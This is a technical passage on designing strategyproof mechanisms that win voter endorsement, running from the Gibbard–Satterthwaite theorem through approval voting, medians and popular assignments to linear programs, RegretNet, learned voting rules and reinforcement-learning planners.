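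### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the ballot would not remove the difficulty. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one option from people's rankings without using chance. If there are finitely many options, at least three, and people may hold any strict ranking, and each option wins for some set of rankings, then the rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a *dictatorship*, meaning that it always picks the same person's favorite.

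*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves Kenneth Arrow's theorem, a related result on combining people's rankings into a single group ranking, by examining which groups of voters can impose their preferences. The same approach works for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem when applied to groups that can block an option. A group can block Y in favor of X if Y never wins when every member prefers X to Y. Under a strategyproof rule that allows any option to win, a group that can block one option in favor of another can do so for every pair, and whenever the voters are split into two groups, exactly one of the groups has this power.

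Now suppose two groups, C and D, can each block, but their overlap cannot. Then the group of everyone outside the overlap must be able to block. Let the voters rank three options as follows, with any other options below them.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both C and D | X | Y | Z |
| Only in D | Y | Z | X |
| Only in C | Z | X | Y |
| In neither | Z | Y | X |

Everyone in C prefers X to Y, so Y cannot win. Everyone in D prefers Y to Z, so Z cannot win. Everyone outside the overlap prefers Z to X, so X cannot win. The rule has to pick something, so the supposition was wrong, and the overlap of two blocking groups can always block. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a single person, the dictator, who can block every option except their own favorite.

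The first three rows of the table form a majority cycle. The proof that people can gain by voting dishonestly therefore relies on the same pattern that can leave a group without a most endorsed mechanism.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds without payments and is separate from Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's result that a strategyproof and efficient mechanism with payments cannot in general balance its budget. An and Du point out that the theorem also applies to a rule that a neural network has learned. A designer can still measure how often people could gain by misreporting and try to make that rarer.

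### Rules that use chance

The vote-share ballot uses chance, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover it. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) characterizes which random rules are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

Two of his examples pass. The first extends the vote-share ballot to any number of options. An official draws one ballot at random, and its top option wins. Voters have no reason to put anything but their favorite first, since their ballot matters only if the official draws it. In the second, the official draws two options at random and uses everyone's rankings to hold a majority vote between them. If a voter prefers X but ranks Y above it, this can change the result only when the official draws X and Y, and then only by making Y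 win.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof random rule is a mixture of two kinds of rule. A *unilateral* rule uses only one particular person's ballot. A *duple* rule always picks one of two particular options. Drawing a ballot is a mixture of unilateral rules, and drawing a pair is a mixture of duple rules.

In his proof, one voter swaps two neighboring options on their ballot, moving Y from just below X to just above it. If the rule is strategyproof, the swap can only shift probability from X to Y. If the swap lowered Y's chances and raised X's, a voter who preferred X could gain by pretending to prefer Y. If it affected any third option, a voter with suitable utilities could gain either by making the swap or by reversing it.

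Next, suppose a second voter swaps Y and Z. This cannot affect X's chances, whether or not the first voter has made their own swap, so it cannot change how much probability the first voter's swap takes away from X. Gibbard extended this argument to show that the amount depends only on the first voter's own ballot and on how the others rank X against Y. He then showed that the amount is the sum of two parts. The part that depends on the voter's own ballot behaves like a unilateral rule, and the part that depends on comparisons between X and Y behaves like a duple rule.

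This also gives another proof of the earlier theorem. A rule without chance gives its winner a probability of 1, so every rule in the mixture must pick that same winner. The rule itself must therefore be unilateral or duple.

Gibbard called mixtures of this sort "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. A designer might make the modest demand that an option never win if everyone prefers some other option to it. With three or more options, this excludes every duple rule, because a duple rule can only pick one of its two options, and everyone might rank both below a third. Only mixtures of dictatorships meet the demand. If the rule must also treat all voters equally, the only one left is the rule that draws a ballot at random, with every ballot equally likely.

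That rule can leave every participant with a lower expected payoff than another mechanism would. Suppose each of three participants has a favorite mechanism that pays them 10 and pays the others less than 1, and a fourth mechanism pays everyone 8. If an official draws a ballot at random, each participant expects less than 4. All three would rather have the fourth mechanism, but it never wins because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never produce a lottery everyone would trade for another are plain dictatorships.

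More detailed ballots would not help much either. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis to ballots of any form, such as numerical grades, provided that each voter has a finite number of ways to fill one in.

### Protecting only some voters

A designer may not need a rule that is safe for every conceivable voter. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks what becomes possible if honesty has to be best only for people with certain utilities. One of the rules he studies elects an option outright if all but $k$ voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. If a voter gets $u_1$ from their first choice, $u_2$ from their second and $u_m$ from their last, honesty is best for them when

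$$u_1 - u_2 \ge k\,(u_2 - u_m).$$

Suppose there are ten voters and $k = 1$. One voter's favorite is A, eight voters' favorite is B, and the last voter's favorite is C. The voter who prefers A has utilities of 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. If this voter is honest, the winner is drawn at random and the voter's expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4. If the voter puts B first instead, B gets nine votes and wins for certain, which gives the voter 8. If B were worth only 4 to this voter, honesty would be better, with an expected utility of 4.2 compared with 4 for lying. The rule is therefore safest among people with a clear favorite.

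Lederer's other results bear more directly on endorsement. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote, and a designer who wants the most endorsed mechanism would naturally insist on choosing it whenever it exists. With exactly three options, the designer can do this and otherwise pick each option with probability one third. Honest voting is then best for any voter who values their second choice exactly halfway between their first and last.

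Participant 2 is such a voter, with payoffs of 3 for Y, 2 for X and 1 for Z. Honest rankings produce the majority cycle, so each mechanism has a one-third chance of winning and participant 2's expected payoff is 2. Participant 2 could make X the Condorcet winner by ranking it first, but the payoff would still be 2. If X were worth 2.5, lying would yield 2.5 and honesty only about 2.2, so a small change in payoffs can remove the protection against lying. With four or more options, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategyproof, even if everyone attaches the same known value to a first choice, a second choice and so on.

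### Approval ballots and medians

Honesty is easier to secure when people's preferences have a simple structure. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn studied *approval voting*, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. They showed that an honest ballot is a dominant strategy for anyone who considers each option either acceptable or unacceptable and is indifferent among the options in each group.

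To see why, suppose such a voter starts with any ballot and corrects it one option at a time. Adding an approval for an acceptable option either changes nothing, brings that option into a tie for first place, or makes it win outright. None of these lowers the chance of an acceptable result. Removing an approval from an unacceptable option cannot lower that chance either. Making all of these corrections produces the honest ballot, which is therefore at least as good as any other.

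A yes-or-no count with a threshold $c_i$ is strategyproof only if participants care about nothing beyond whether the result meets their threshold. Participant 1 gets 3 from X, 2 from Z and 1 from Y, and might honestly regard both X and Z as acceptable. If X and Z are about to tie for first place, approving both leads to a coin toss worth 2.5 on average, while approving only X secures 3. But if Y and Z are about to tie and X is far behind, participant 1 does better to approve Z as well.

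The other standard exception concerns options that lie along a line. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are setting a yearly fee for maintaining the lane. Their ideal fees are 20, 40 and 60, and each likes a fee less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

If the association averages the reports, honest reports produce a fee of 40. By reporting 100 instead of 60, Carla can raise the fee to 53.3, which is closer to her ideal. If the association uses the median, the same lie leaves the fee at 40. Carla can move the median only by reporting less than 40, which would take it further from her ideal. Ana can only raise the median, and she wants a lower fee. Ben already has the fee he wants.

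Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this type. As Novikov explains, an efficient rule that treats everyone alike is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences if and only if it takes the median of the $n$ ideals and $n-1$ fixed numbers, known as *phantom voters*. With phantoms at 0 and 100, the fee is the ordinary median. With both at 50, the fee is the median of 20, 40, 50, 50 and 60, which is 50. A designer can use phantoms to build in a default without giving anyone a reason to lie.

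The ordinary median is also a good target for endorsement because, with an odd number of voters, it beats any other value in a majority vote. For instance, Ana and Ben both vote against raising the fee from 40 to 45. If the mechanisms in a family differ only in one number, such as the percentage of a shared fund that members divide equally, a designer can therefore get both honest reports and majority support. This works only if people's preferences over that number are single-peaked. Someone who likes a middle value less than either extreme would violate this condition.

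### Popular assignments

Sometimes honesty and popularity conflict more directly. Suppose the residents must divide three parking spaces, one each, without payments. An assignment is *popular* if no other assignment would beat it in a majority vote in which people consider only their own space.

If all three rank the spaces in the order near, middle, far, no assignment is popular. Suppose Ana gets the near space, Ben the middle one and Carla the far one. Ben and Carla would both vote for an assignment that moves each of them up a place and sends Ana to the far space. Any other assignment loses in the same way. But there is always a popular random assignment, meaning one against which no other assignment wins more votes on average. Popular random assignments are a special case of the maximal lotteries that solved the earlier majority cycle.

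Haris Aziz, Felix Brandt and Paul Stursberg proved in 2013 that no rule can always choose a popular random assignment and also be strategyproof when there are three or more people. The result applies when there are as many objects as people, everyone has a strict ranking, and strategyproof means that honesty is best for all utilities that fit a person's ranking.

The parking example proves that, with three people, no rule that always chooses a popular random assignment can guarantee honest voting. When all the rankings agree, the only popular random assignment gives each resident an equal chance of each space. If Ben falsely claims to like the middle space best, every popular random assignment gives him that space for certain and leaves the other two to Ana and Carla. If the spaces are worth 10, 8 and 0 to Ben, he gets 8 by lying, compared with an average of 6 by being honest.

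The lie does not always benefit Ben. If his values were 10, 2 and 0, honesty would give him 4 and the lie only 2. A weaker requirement, *weak strategyproofness*, rules out only lies that would benefit a participant whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. In *Majority Graphs of Assignment Problems and Properties of Popular Random Assignments*, Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland (2017) proved that with seven or more participants, no rule that always selects a popular random assignment can meet even this requirement, however it chooses when there are several. In their example, an honest participant gets their fourth choice with a probability of at least 1/2 and their third choice otherwise. By moving the third choice to the top of their ranking and the fourth to the bottom, the participant cuts the chance of getting the fourth to at most 2/5 and gets the third the rest of the time. The lie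 therefore benefits them for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

These results concern participants who submit false rankings. Brandt and colleagues also cite a finding that participants cannot gain by abstaining under a popular rule, even in groups.

A designer who puts honesty first can use a *serial dictatorship*, in which people take turns picking their favorite remaining object. It is strategyproof because nobody can gain by picking anything else, and drawing the order at random makes it fairer. It can produce unpopular assignments, but Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* that each assignment it produces loses at most half of its majority contests with other assignments.

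Unequal voting power can remove the conflict between honesty and popularity. *Popular Mechanisms* considers votes with different weights and identifies serial dictatorships that are both strategyproof and popular. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and pick spaces in that order. Under any other assignment, the first person whose space changes gets a worse one, because they chose the best that was left. That person outweighs everyone after them combined, so the change fails. This result depends on Ana being able to outvote Ben and Carla together.

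In these examples, people vote on assignments. Thakur (2021) instead lets them vote on the assignment procedure. The paper links popularity to plurality voting and Pareto efficiency to unanimity, and introduces a separate condition, majority stability, for majority voting.

### Votes cast and true approval

A ballot can also reward people for voting a particular way. Suppose the association introduces a parking rule that costs each resident 20. The association then asks residents whether they approve and pays one coin for every yes. If the answers don't affect whether the rule stays, each resident does best to say yes, so the association counts three approvals even though nobody approves of the rule.

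Making the vote binding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a majority decides and each resident expects the other two to vote yes, a resident who votes no would forfeit the coin without changing the result, so a unanimous yes is an equilibrium. More generally, a resident with probability $q$ of deciding the result gains 1 by voting yes and loses $20q$ on average. She votes yes whenever $q$ is below 5 percent, as it would be in most large groups.

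If $m_i$ is the ballot that participant $i$ casts, the designer has to choose between two different targets:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[m_i = \text{yes}\big]}_{\text{ballots cast}} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[u_i(M, v) \ge c_i\big]}_{\text{true approval}}.$$

In the parking example, the first sum is 3 and the second is 0. A program that maximizes the first could settle on the payment as the easiest way to raise its score. If every resident instead received a coin when the rule passed, however they voted, the coin would be part of what they were voting on, and it would win over only those people for whom it made the rule acceptable.

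Under the revelation principle, mechanisms with honest reports can reproduce the outcomes of any other mechanism. A designer who targets true approval can use this principle, because true approval depends only on people's types and the outcome. But a designer who counts ballots cannot assume that the highest-scoring mechanism is an honest one. For example, a go-between could ask the residents for their true opinions, submit a yes for each of them and pass on the coins. The outcome would be the same, and the residents would have no reason to lie to the go-between, but their honest reports would show no approval.

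Even then, Novikov warns that the usual argument requires each participant's best message to depend only on their own type. This can fail when people know each other's preferences. In some cases, a go-between that takes people's true ideals and works out the equilibrium for them is still strategyproof. For example, if the association averages the reported fees and allows reports from 0 to 100, residents with ideals of 20, 40 and 60 reach an equilibrium by reporting 0, 20 and 100, which gives a fee of 40. A go-between for this rule is equivalent to a median with phantoms at 33.3 and 66.7, so it is strategyproof.

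A go-between can't guarantee honesty in the two-round vote on X, Y and Z. Participant 2 had a reason to vote for X only because of how the other two would vote, so a go-between acting for all three would have to ask for everyone's rankings before working out the best votes. It would then be using a rule that picks one of three options from the rankings, without chance and without a dictator. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for some set of preferences at least one participant could gain by lying about their ranking.

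## Choosing a method for finding the mechanism

After the designer decides what counts as endorsement and how strong a guarantee of honesty to demand, a computer has to find the mechanism. Some methods list every case and solve for the best rule exactly. Others train a neural network or have a language model write the rule as code. Nearly all of them were built to maximize welfare or revenue, and some can be adapted to maximize a vote count more easily than others.

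### Linear programs

The method of Conitzer and Sandholm treats a mechanism as a table. It has a row for every combination of types $v$ and a column for every outcome $o$. Each entry $x(v,o)$ is the probability that the mechanism picks $o$ when the participants report $v$. The designer supplies the probability $P(v)$ of each combination and a number $g(v,o)$ for how good each outcome would be, and the computer solves

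$$\max_x \sum_v P(v) \sum_o g(v,o)\, x(v,o)$$

subject to $x(v,o) \ge 0$, $\sum_o x(v,o) = 1$ and, for every participant $i$ and false report $b_i$,

$$\sum_o u_i(v_i,o)\, x\big((v_i,v_{-i}),o\big) \;\ge\; \sum_o u_i(v_i,o)\, x\big((b_i,v_{-i}),o\big).$$

The last condition is strategyproofness. For the Bayesian version, the designer averages both sides of the inequality over the other participants' types. The program only multiplies the unknown entries by known numbers and adds the results, so it is a *linear program*, which computers can solve exactly and quickly for its size.

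The difficulty is the size of the problem. Two participants with ten types each and five outcomes need 500 entries and about 2,000 honesty conditions, which is easy to solve. Twenty residents with two types each have more than a million combinations of types. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the same rapid growth in auctions as the designer distinguishes more finely between bidders' values. A rule that treats identical residents alike needs far fewer rows, because only the number of residents of each type matters.

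The entries can be fractions, so the mechanism may use chance, which sometimes raises expected welfare. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, Ana and Ben choose among three options. Ben values them at 0, 0 and 4. Ana is equally likely to value them at 1, 2 and 0 (type A) or at 8, 2 and 0 (type B). The best honest rule without chance picks the second option for type A and the first option for type B, and its expected welfare is 5. A better rule tosses a coin between the second and third options when Ana is type A. She then expects 1, the same as she would get by pretending to be type B, and expected welfare rises to 5.5.

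Requiring a mechanism to be deterministic also makes the search much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with two participants and welfare as the target, so no known method solves every case quickly. For strategyproof mechanisms, their proof starts from a network of points, some joined by lines, and gives each participant one possible type per point. When both participants have the same type, the mechanism can give them 2 each or 1 each. If it gives 2 each at two joined points, one participant can gain by lying. Finding the best mechanism therefore requires finding the largest set of points with no two joined, which is a well-known hard problem.

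Payments can remove the difficulty if they may leave the group, because the Clarke–Groves scheme then maximizes welfare easily (Conitzer 2026, *Open problem*). Conitzer lists as unknown whether a computer can always quickly find the best deterministic mechanism when payments must sum to zero and no honest participant may lose. Conitzer adds that lotteries would be unacceptable in many real applications, which matters even more to a designer who wants approval.

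### Counting approvals in the program

If participants judge only the outcome, approval fits into the linear program without any change. The designer sets $g(v,o)$ to the number of participants who approve of outcome $o$ when their types are $v$.

Suppose three residents are considering a project. Each is equally likely to like it (+1) or dislike it (−3), and approves of the outcome if it is the one they prefer.

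| Residents who like it | Probability | Welfare if built | Approvals if built | Approvals if not built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1/8 | −9 | 0 | 3 |

A program that maximizes welfare builds the project only if all three like it. This gives an expected welfare of 0.375 and an average of 1.875 approvals out of 3. A program that maximizes approvals builds the project if at least two like it, which raises the average to 2.25 approvals but lowers expected welfare to 0. Both rules are strategyproof, because saying you like the project can only make it more likely to be built.

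The program is no longer linear when residents judge the rule instead of the outcome, for example when each resident knows their own type and approves of a rule if it leaves them, on average, no worse off than never building.

| Rule | Expected utility if one likes the project | Expected utility if one dislikes it | Average approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build if all three like it | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
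| Build if at least two like it | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The ranking is now reversed, although the residents and the rules are the same. A family of rules between the two always builds when all three residents like the project and builds with probability $q$ when exactly two do. A resident who dislikes the project has an expected payoff of $-0.75q$, so the average number of approvals falls from 3 to 1.5 as soon as $q$ rises above zero, a jump that no linear formula can produce.

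The designer can represent the jump with a yes/no variable $z_i(v_i)$ for each type of each participant. If $\bar u_i(v_i)$ is that type's expected utility under the rule and $c_i$ is again the participant's approval threshold, the program becomes

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z_i(v_i)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar u_i(v_i) \ge c_i - K\big(1 - z_i(v_i)\big), \quad z_i(v_i) \in \{0,1\},$$

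together with the earlier conditions. Setting $z_i(v_i)$ to 1 earns an approval but forces the rule to deserve it. Setting it to 0 gives up the approval, and the large constant $K$ then makes the condition harmless.

This is an *integer program*, which is generally much harder to solve. The project example needs six yes/no variables, which can take 64 combinations of values. The designer needs more variables if people judge a lottery once everyone's type is known. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, if Ana accepts anything worth at least 1 to her, she would accept the coin toss every time but its result only half the time. With a separate variable for each resident and each combination of types, the project example would need 24 variables, which can take almost 17 million combinations of values. Good solvers avoid checking most of these, but the exact method is still best suited to small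 groups with few types.

### RegretNet

A table also can't list every value when values vary continuously. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting et al., 2017) replaced the table with a pair of neural networks called RegretNet, which *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) describes. An allocation network takes everyone's bids and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, with a dummy bidder who gets whatever goes unsold. A payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value they reported for what they receive. An honest bidder therefore can't expect to pay more than what they receive is worth to them.

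Nothing in this design makes bidders honest, so the training has to. For each sampled set of bidders, an inner loop starts from a false bid and adjusts it step by step in whatever direction raises the bidder's utility. The gain from the best false bid it finds is an estimate of the bidder's regret $r_i$. An outer loop then adjusts the networks to reduce

$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i r_i^2.$$

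From time to time, the program also raises each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho r_i$, so the penalty on lying keeps growing as long as participants can gain by lying. This is an *augmented Lagrangian* method. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that the starting values of $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ affect how much revenue the final mechanism gives up for lower regret.

In five auctions where the best possible revenue was already known, RegretNet came within about 1 percent of it, with measured regret below 0.001. In one of them it earned 0.554, above the optimum of 0.550. A strategyproof auction cannot exceed the optimum on average, so the excess must come from either the small remaining regret or chance in the test sample.

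The method doesn't guarantee honesty, because the inner loop can miss the most profitable lie and so underestimate regret. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) studies this problem. Exact checks are possible in some small cases, and all the RegretNet auctions in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) passed one.

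### A smooth count of votes

To aim for approval, the designer can replace revenue with votes against a rival mechanism. Let $u_i$ be participant $i$'s utility under the new mechanism and $u_i'$ their utility under the rival. An exact vote count gives the training nothing to follow, because a small change to the network almost never changes anyone's vote. The usual solution is to replace the sudden jump with an S-shaped curve:

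$$\sum_i \sigma\big(s(u_i - u_i')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A tie counts as half a vote, a large gain as nearly one and a large loss as nearly zero. The slope $s$ controls how sharply the curve rises. Raising participant $i$'s utility slightly increases the count at a rate of

$$s\,\sigma(z_i)\big(1 - \sigma(z_i)\big), \quad \text{where } z_i = s(u_i - u_i').$$

This rate is the *gradient*, and it determines which people the training favors. In the earlier contest, for example, payoffs of (0, 4, 4) beat (12, 3, 3) by two votes to one.

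| Slope $s$ | Smooth count for (0, 4, 4) | Gradient for the participant 12 behind | Gradient for each participant 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.000006 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 1.76 | almost 0 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 2.00 | almost 0 | 0.0005 |

An even contest would score 1.5, so at a slope of 0.1 the program selects (12, 3, 3), the mechanism that loses the vote. When the slope $s$ is small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, and the smooth count is roughly a constant plus $\tfrac{s}{4}$ times the total difference in utility. A designer who sets the slope too low is therefore still maximizing welfare. In this example, the program's choice changes at a slope of about 1.1.

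A steep slope gives an accurate count but hardly any gradient. At a slope of 10, only participants who are very close to a tie affect the training. The person who is 12 behind has no effect, since no small improvement could win their vote. A designer can start with a gentle slope and steepen it during training, but the early stages will then favor mechanisms with high welfare. The right slope also depends on the units, so switching from dollars to cents requires dividing $s$ by 100.

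The regret penalty stays in place, and the count uses people's true types rather than their ballots. The program therefore optimizes for true approval, provided the designer has sampled realistic types and described their utilities correctly.

### Menus with built-in honesty

The penalty is unnecessary when there is only one participant. For this case, Dütting and colleagues also introduced RochetNet, which learns a menu. Each option on the menu has a price and gives the bidder some probability of getting each item. The mechanism picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their bid. Lying can't get the bidder an option they like better, so every menu is strategyproof, even halfway through training. RochetNet's revenue was within 0.002 of the optimum in all five of the auctions described above.

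The guarantee doesn't carry over easily to several participants, whose choices may conflict. Two people might pick the same item, for instance.

Menus also illustrate a problem with maximizing votes instead of revenue. Suppose one buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival mechanism sells it for 0.50. A mechanism with a lower price $r$ is better for every buyer who values the item above $r$ and makes no difference to the rest. If indifferent buyers split their votes evenly, it wins a share of $1 - r/2$. A price of 0.49 wins about 75 percent of the votes and barely reduces the seller's expected revenue. A price of zero wins every vote but raises no money, so the program will sacrifice revenue for votes unless the designer adds a budget constraint.

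### Learning what people consider fair

To use the smooth count, the designer must be able to write down what each participant wants. But people may care about things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether the result is fair. Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, added a second network to RegretNet that learns such preferences from examples.

The program compares each possible allocation with several others. An allocation that does worse than most of them becomes a negative example, and any other becomes a positive one. The second network learns to give each allocation a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the preference. The main training then maximizes revenue plus this score, with the usual penalty for regret.

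As RegretNet improves, it produces allocations unlike those the scoring network was trained on. The researchers retrained the scoring network every five passes through the data, using 5,000 new allocations each time. To save money, they had the scoring network label these allocations itself. Retraining keeps the scoring network up to date with the auction, but using its own labels could also reinforce its errors in predicting what people like.

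Peri and colleagues first tested PreferenceNet on three mathematical definitions of fairness. It performed nearly as well as a version of RegretNet that was given the definition directly, although both struggled to enforce minimum quotas in auctions with many bidders. In a later survey, 140 participants applied a stated definition of fairness, and in another, 345 compared pairs of auction results without any definition. They trained PreferenceNet on these answers and report that it captured people's preferences.

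The score differs somewhat from an endorsement because the people surveyed judged auctions from outside, with nothing to gain or lose, and because the scoring network takes only who gets what as input, without the prices. A bidder might consider an allocation fair and still vote against the auction because the price was too high. However, people with no stake in the result also have little reason to answer dishonestly.

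### Learned voting rules

When participants rank options instead of bidding, a network can learn the voting rule. An and Du trace this approach through *Learning to Elect* by Anil and Bao (2021) and *DeepVoting* by Matone and colleagues (2024). The designer can build some requirements into the network, such as ignoring the order in which ballots arrive, and add others as penalties during training.

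A rule with a single adjustable number shows how this works. Each ballot gives 1 point to its first choice, $w$ points to its second and none to its third. Seven people vote:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A scores 3, B scores $2 + 5w$ and C scores $2 + 2w$. When $w = 0$, the rule is plurality voting and A wins, although a majority prefers B to each of the others. B wins once $w$ exceeds 0.2.

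Raising $w$ from 0.10 to 0.15 doesn't change the winner, so an exact count of approvals wouldn't indicate which way to adjust $w$ during training. If the rule instead picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, the same change raises B's chance from about 30 to 34 percent, so training can keep raising $w$. After training, the designer can go back to choosing the option with the highest score.

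A count of approvals can also miss differences in manipulability. At $w = 0.22$, B wins with 3.10 points, but one of A's supporters can make A win by ranking B last, which reduces B to 2.88. At $w = 0.5$ (the Borda count), B wins with 4.5 points, and no single voter can gain by lying in this election. Both rules elect B from honest ballots, so the designer has to separately measure the gains from lying. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, training can't in general remove these gains entirely.

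### Designing for the equilibrium

Another approach is to predict what people will do, whether or not they are honest, and design for that. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) connects two networks. The first proposes the payoffs of a game, and the second, trained beforehand, predicts an equilibrium of that game. The training measures how well the predicted equilibrium meets the designer's goal, then works backwards through the second network to compute how changes in the payoffs would affect behavior.

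The prediction is a *correlated equilibrium* or a looser variant of it. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by doing something else. Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the method picks the most random one. This makes the prediction unique and, with a small tolerance for profitable deviations, smooth enough for training. Thoma and colleagues applied the method to contracts, machine scheduling and finding payoffs that produce a given behavior. For each task, they trained one network to handle games with two to sixteen actions per player.

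The choice of equilibrium can determine whether people endorse a mechanism. Suppose two neighbors each decide whether to help clear snow from the lane. Each gets 2 if both help, 1 if neither does and 0 if only one does. In the most random correlated equilibrium, both help 26 percent of the time, neither helps 37 percent of the time and only one helps the remaining 37 percent. Each neighbor then expects about 0.89. If a rival mechanism gives each of them 1.5, the program would predict that both vote for the rival. But if the neighbors settle into helping each other, both get 2 and vote for this mechanism instead.

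If the network is trained to maximize yes ballots instead of true approval, it could also learn to pay for votes, as in the earlier parking example.

### Rules written as code

Language models can help search for rules that people can read. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) applied this approach to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Their program prompts GPT-4o mini to write a rule as a short Python function that gives each project a priority. The city then funds projects in order of priority, skipping any it can no longer afford. The program tests each function on real elections, keeps the best and prompts the model to combine or modify them.

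A function's grade is the welfare it achieves as a share of the maximum possible, minus 1 if its fairness falls below a threshold. The fairness measure covers groups that agree on some projects and whose share of the budget would pay for those projects. It compares what the worst-off member of each group gets with what those projects would have given them, and averages the result over the groups.

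One of the rules it found gives each project the priority

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{share of voters who approve}}}{1 + \text{cost} / \text{budget}}.$$

The researchers used 617 elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. They developed the rules on small elections and tested them on others, including 225 approval elections with at least 1,000 voters each. The table gives results for those 225, with a voter's satisfaction measured by the money spent on projects they approved.

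| Rule | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum welfare | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Most approvals first | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Rules written by the language model | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Equal shares, with leftover money going to the most approved projects | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Sequential Phragmén, another proportional rule | 0.695 | 0.956 |

The language model's rules achieved more welfare than the proportional rules but were somewhat less fair. If a voter's satisfaction is instead the number of funded projects they approved, total welfare is the number of approvals the funded projects received, which is close to an endorsement count. On that measure, the language model's rules scored 0.986. The simple rule of funding the most approved projects first scored 0.984 and was fairer (0.967 against 0.941). A simple hand-made rule may therefore be hard to beat when votes are the target.

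Readable code also doesn't stop voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the budget is 100, and two projects costing 50 and 60 each have the approval of five voters out of ten. The city can't afford both. The formula above gives the cheaper project a priority of 0.47 and the other 0.44, so the city funds the cheaper one. A voter who approves of both but prefers the expensive one can withdraw their approval from the cheaper project, which lowers its priority to 0.42, and the expensive project wins. A designer could subtract such gains from a rule's grade. The search needs only a number for each rule, so it could also count votes exactly instead of using a smooth curve.

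### Planners trained for welfare

The methods so far mostly deal with a single decision. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over many steps, suits mechanisms that operate for a long time. Researchers have mainly used it to raise welfare, so its results help show how far people also approve of mechanisms designed for that goal.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income tax rates in a simulated economy. The workers in it gather materials, trade and build houses over ten tax years, and they learn how to earn the most for the least work while the planner learns to set taxes. Learning is unstable because each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so the researchers let the workers practice under random taxes before the planner began to optimize.

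In a simple one-step economy, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's established formula. In the full simulation with four workers, it beat that formula by 8 percent on a weighted average of the workers' utilities and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers in the same layout, the gains were about 2 and 9 percent. The planner did better than the formula even though high earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax. However, the workers were simulated, and the study didn't measure whether they approved of the taxes.

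Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested their planner on people. Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units. In each round, the planner divides units among the players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, up to the pool's limit of 200. If the planner hands out the whole pool, the players must return about 71 percent of it to keep it from shrinking, but each player is tempted to keep more.

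The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then trained the planner on these simulated players to maximize the total amount that players kept. They compared the planner with giving human groups equal shares, shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, or a mixture of the two. Under equal shares, the pool usually collapsed. Proportional shares often kept the pool going but shut out anyone who returned nothing. The trained planner produced about 150 percent more for the players than proportional shares, with less inequality. It tended to exclude players who returned little for only a few rounds and then made them a generous offer.

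The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. If the pool holds $R$ units and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the last round, the player receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1 - w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 90 percent full, $w$ is only about 0.1, so the division is almost entirely proportional. In human groups this rule produced about as much as the planner and spread it more evenly.

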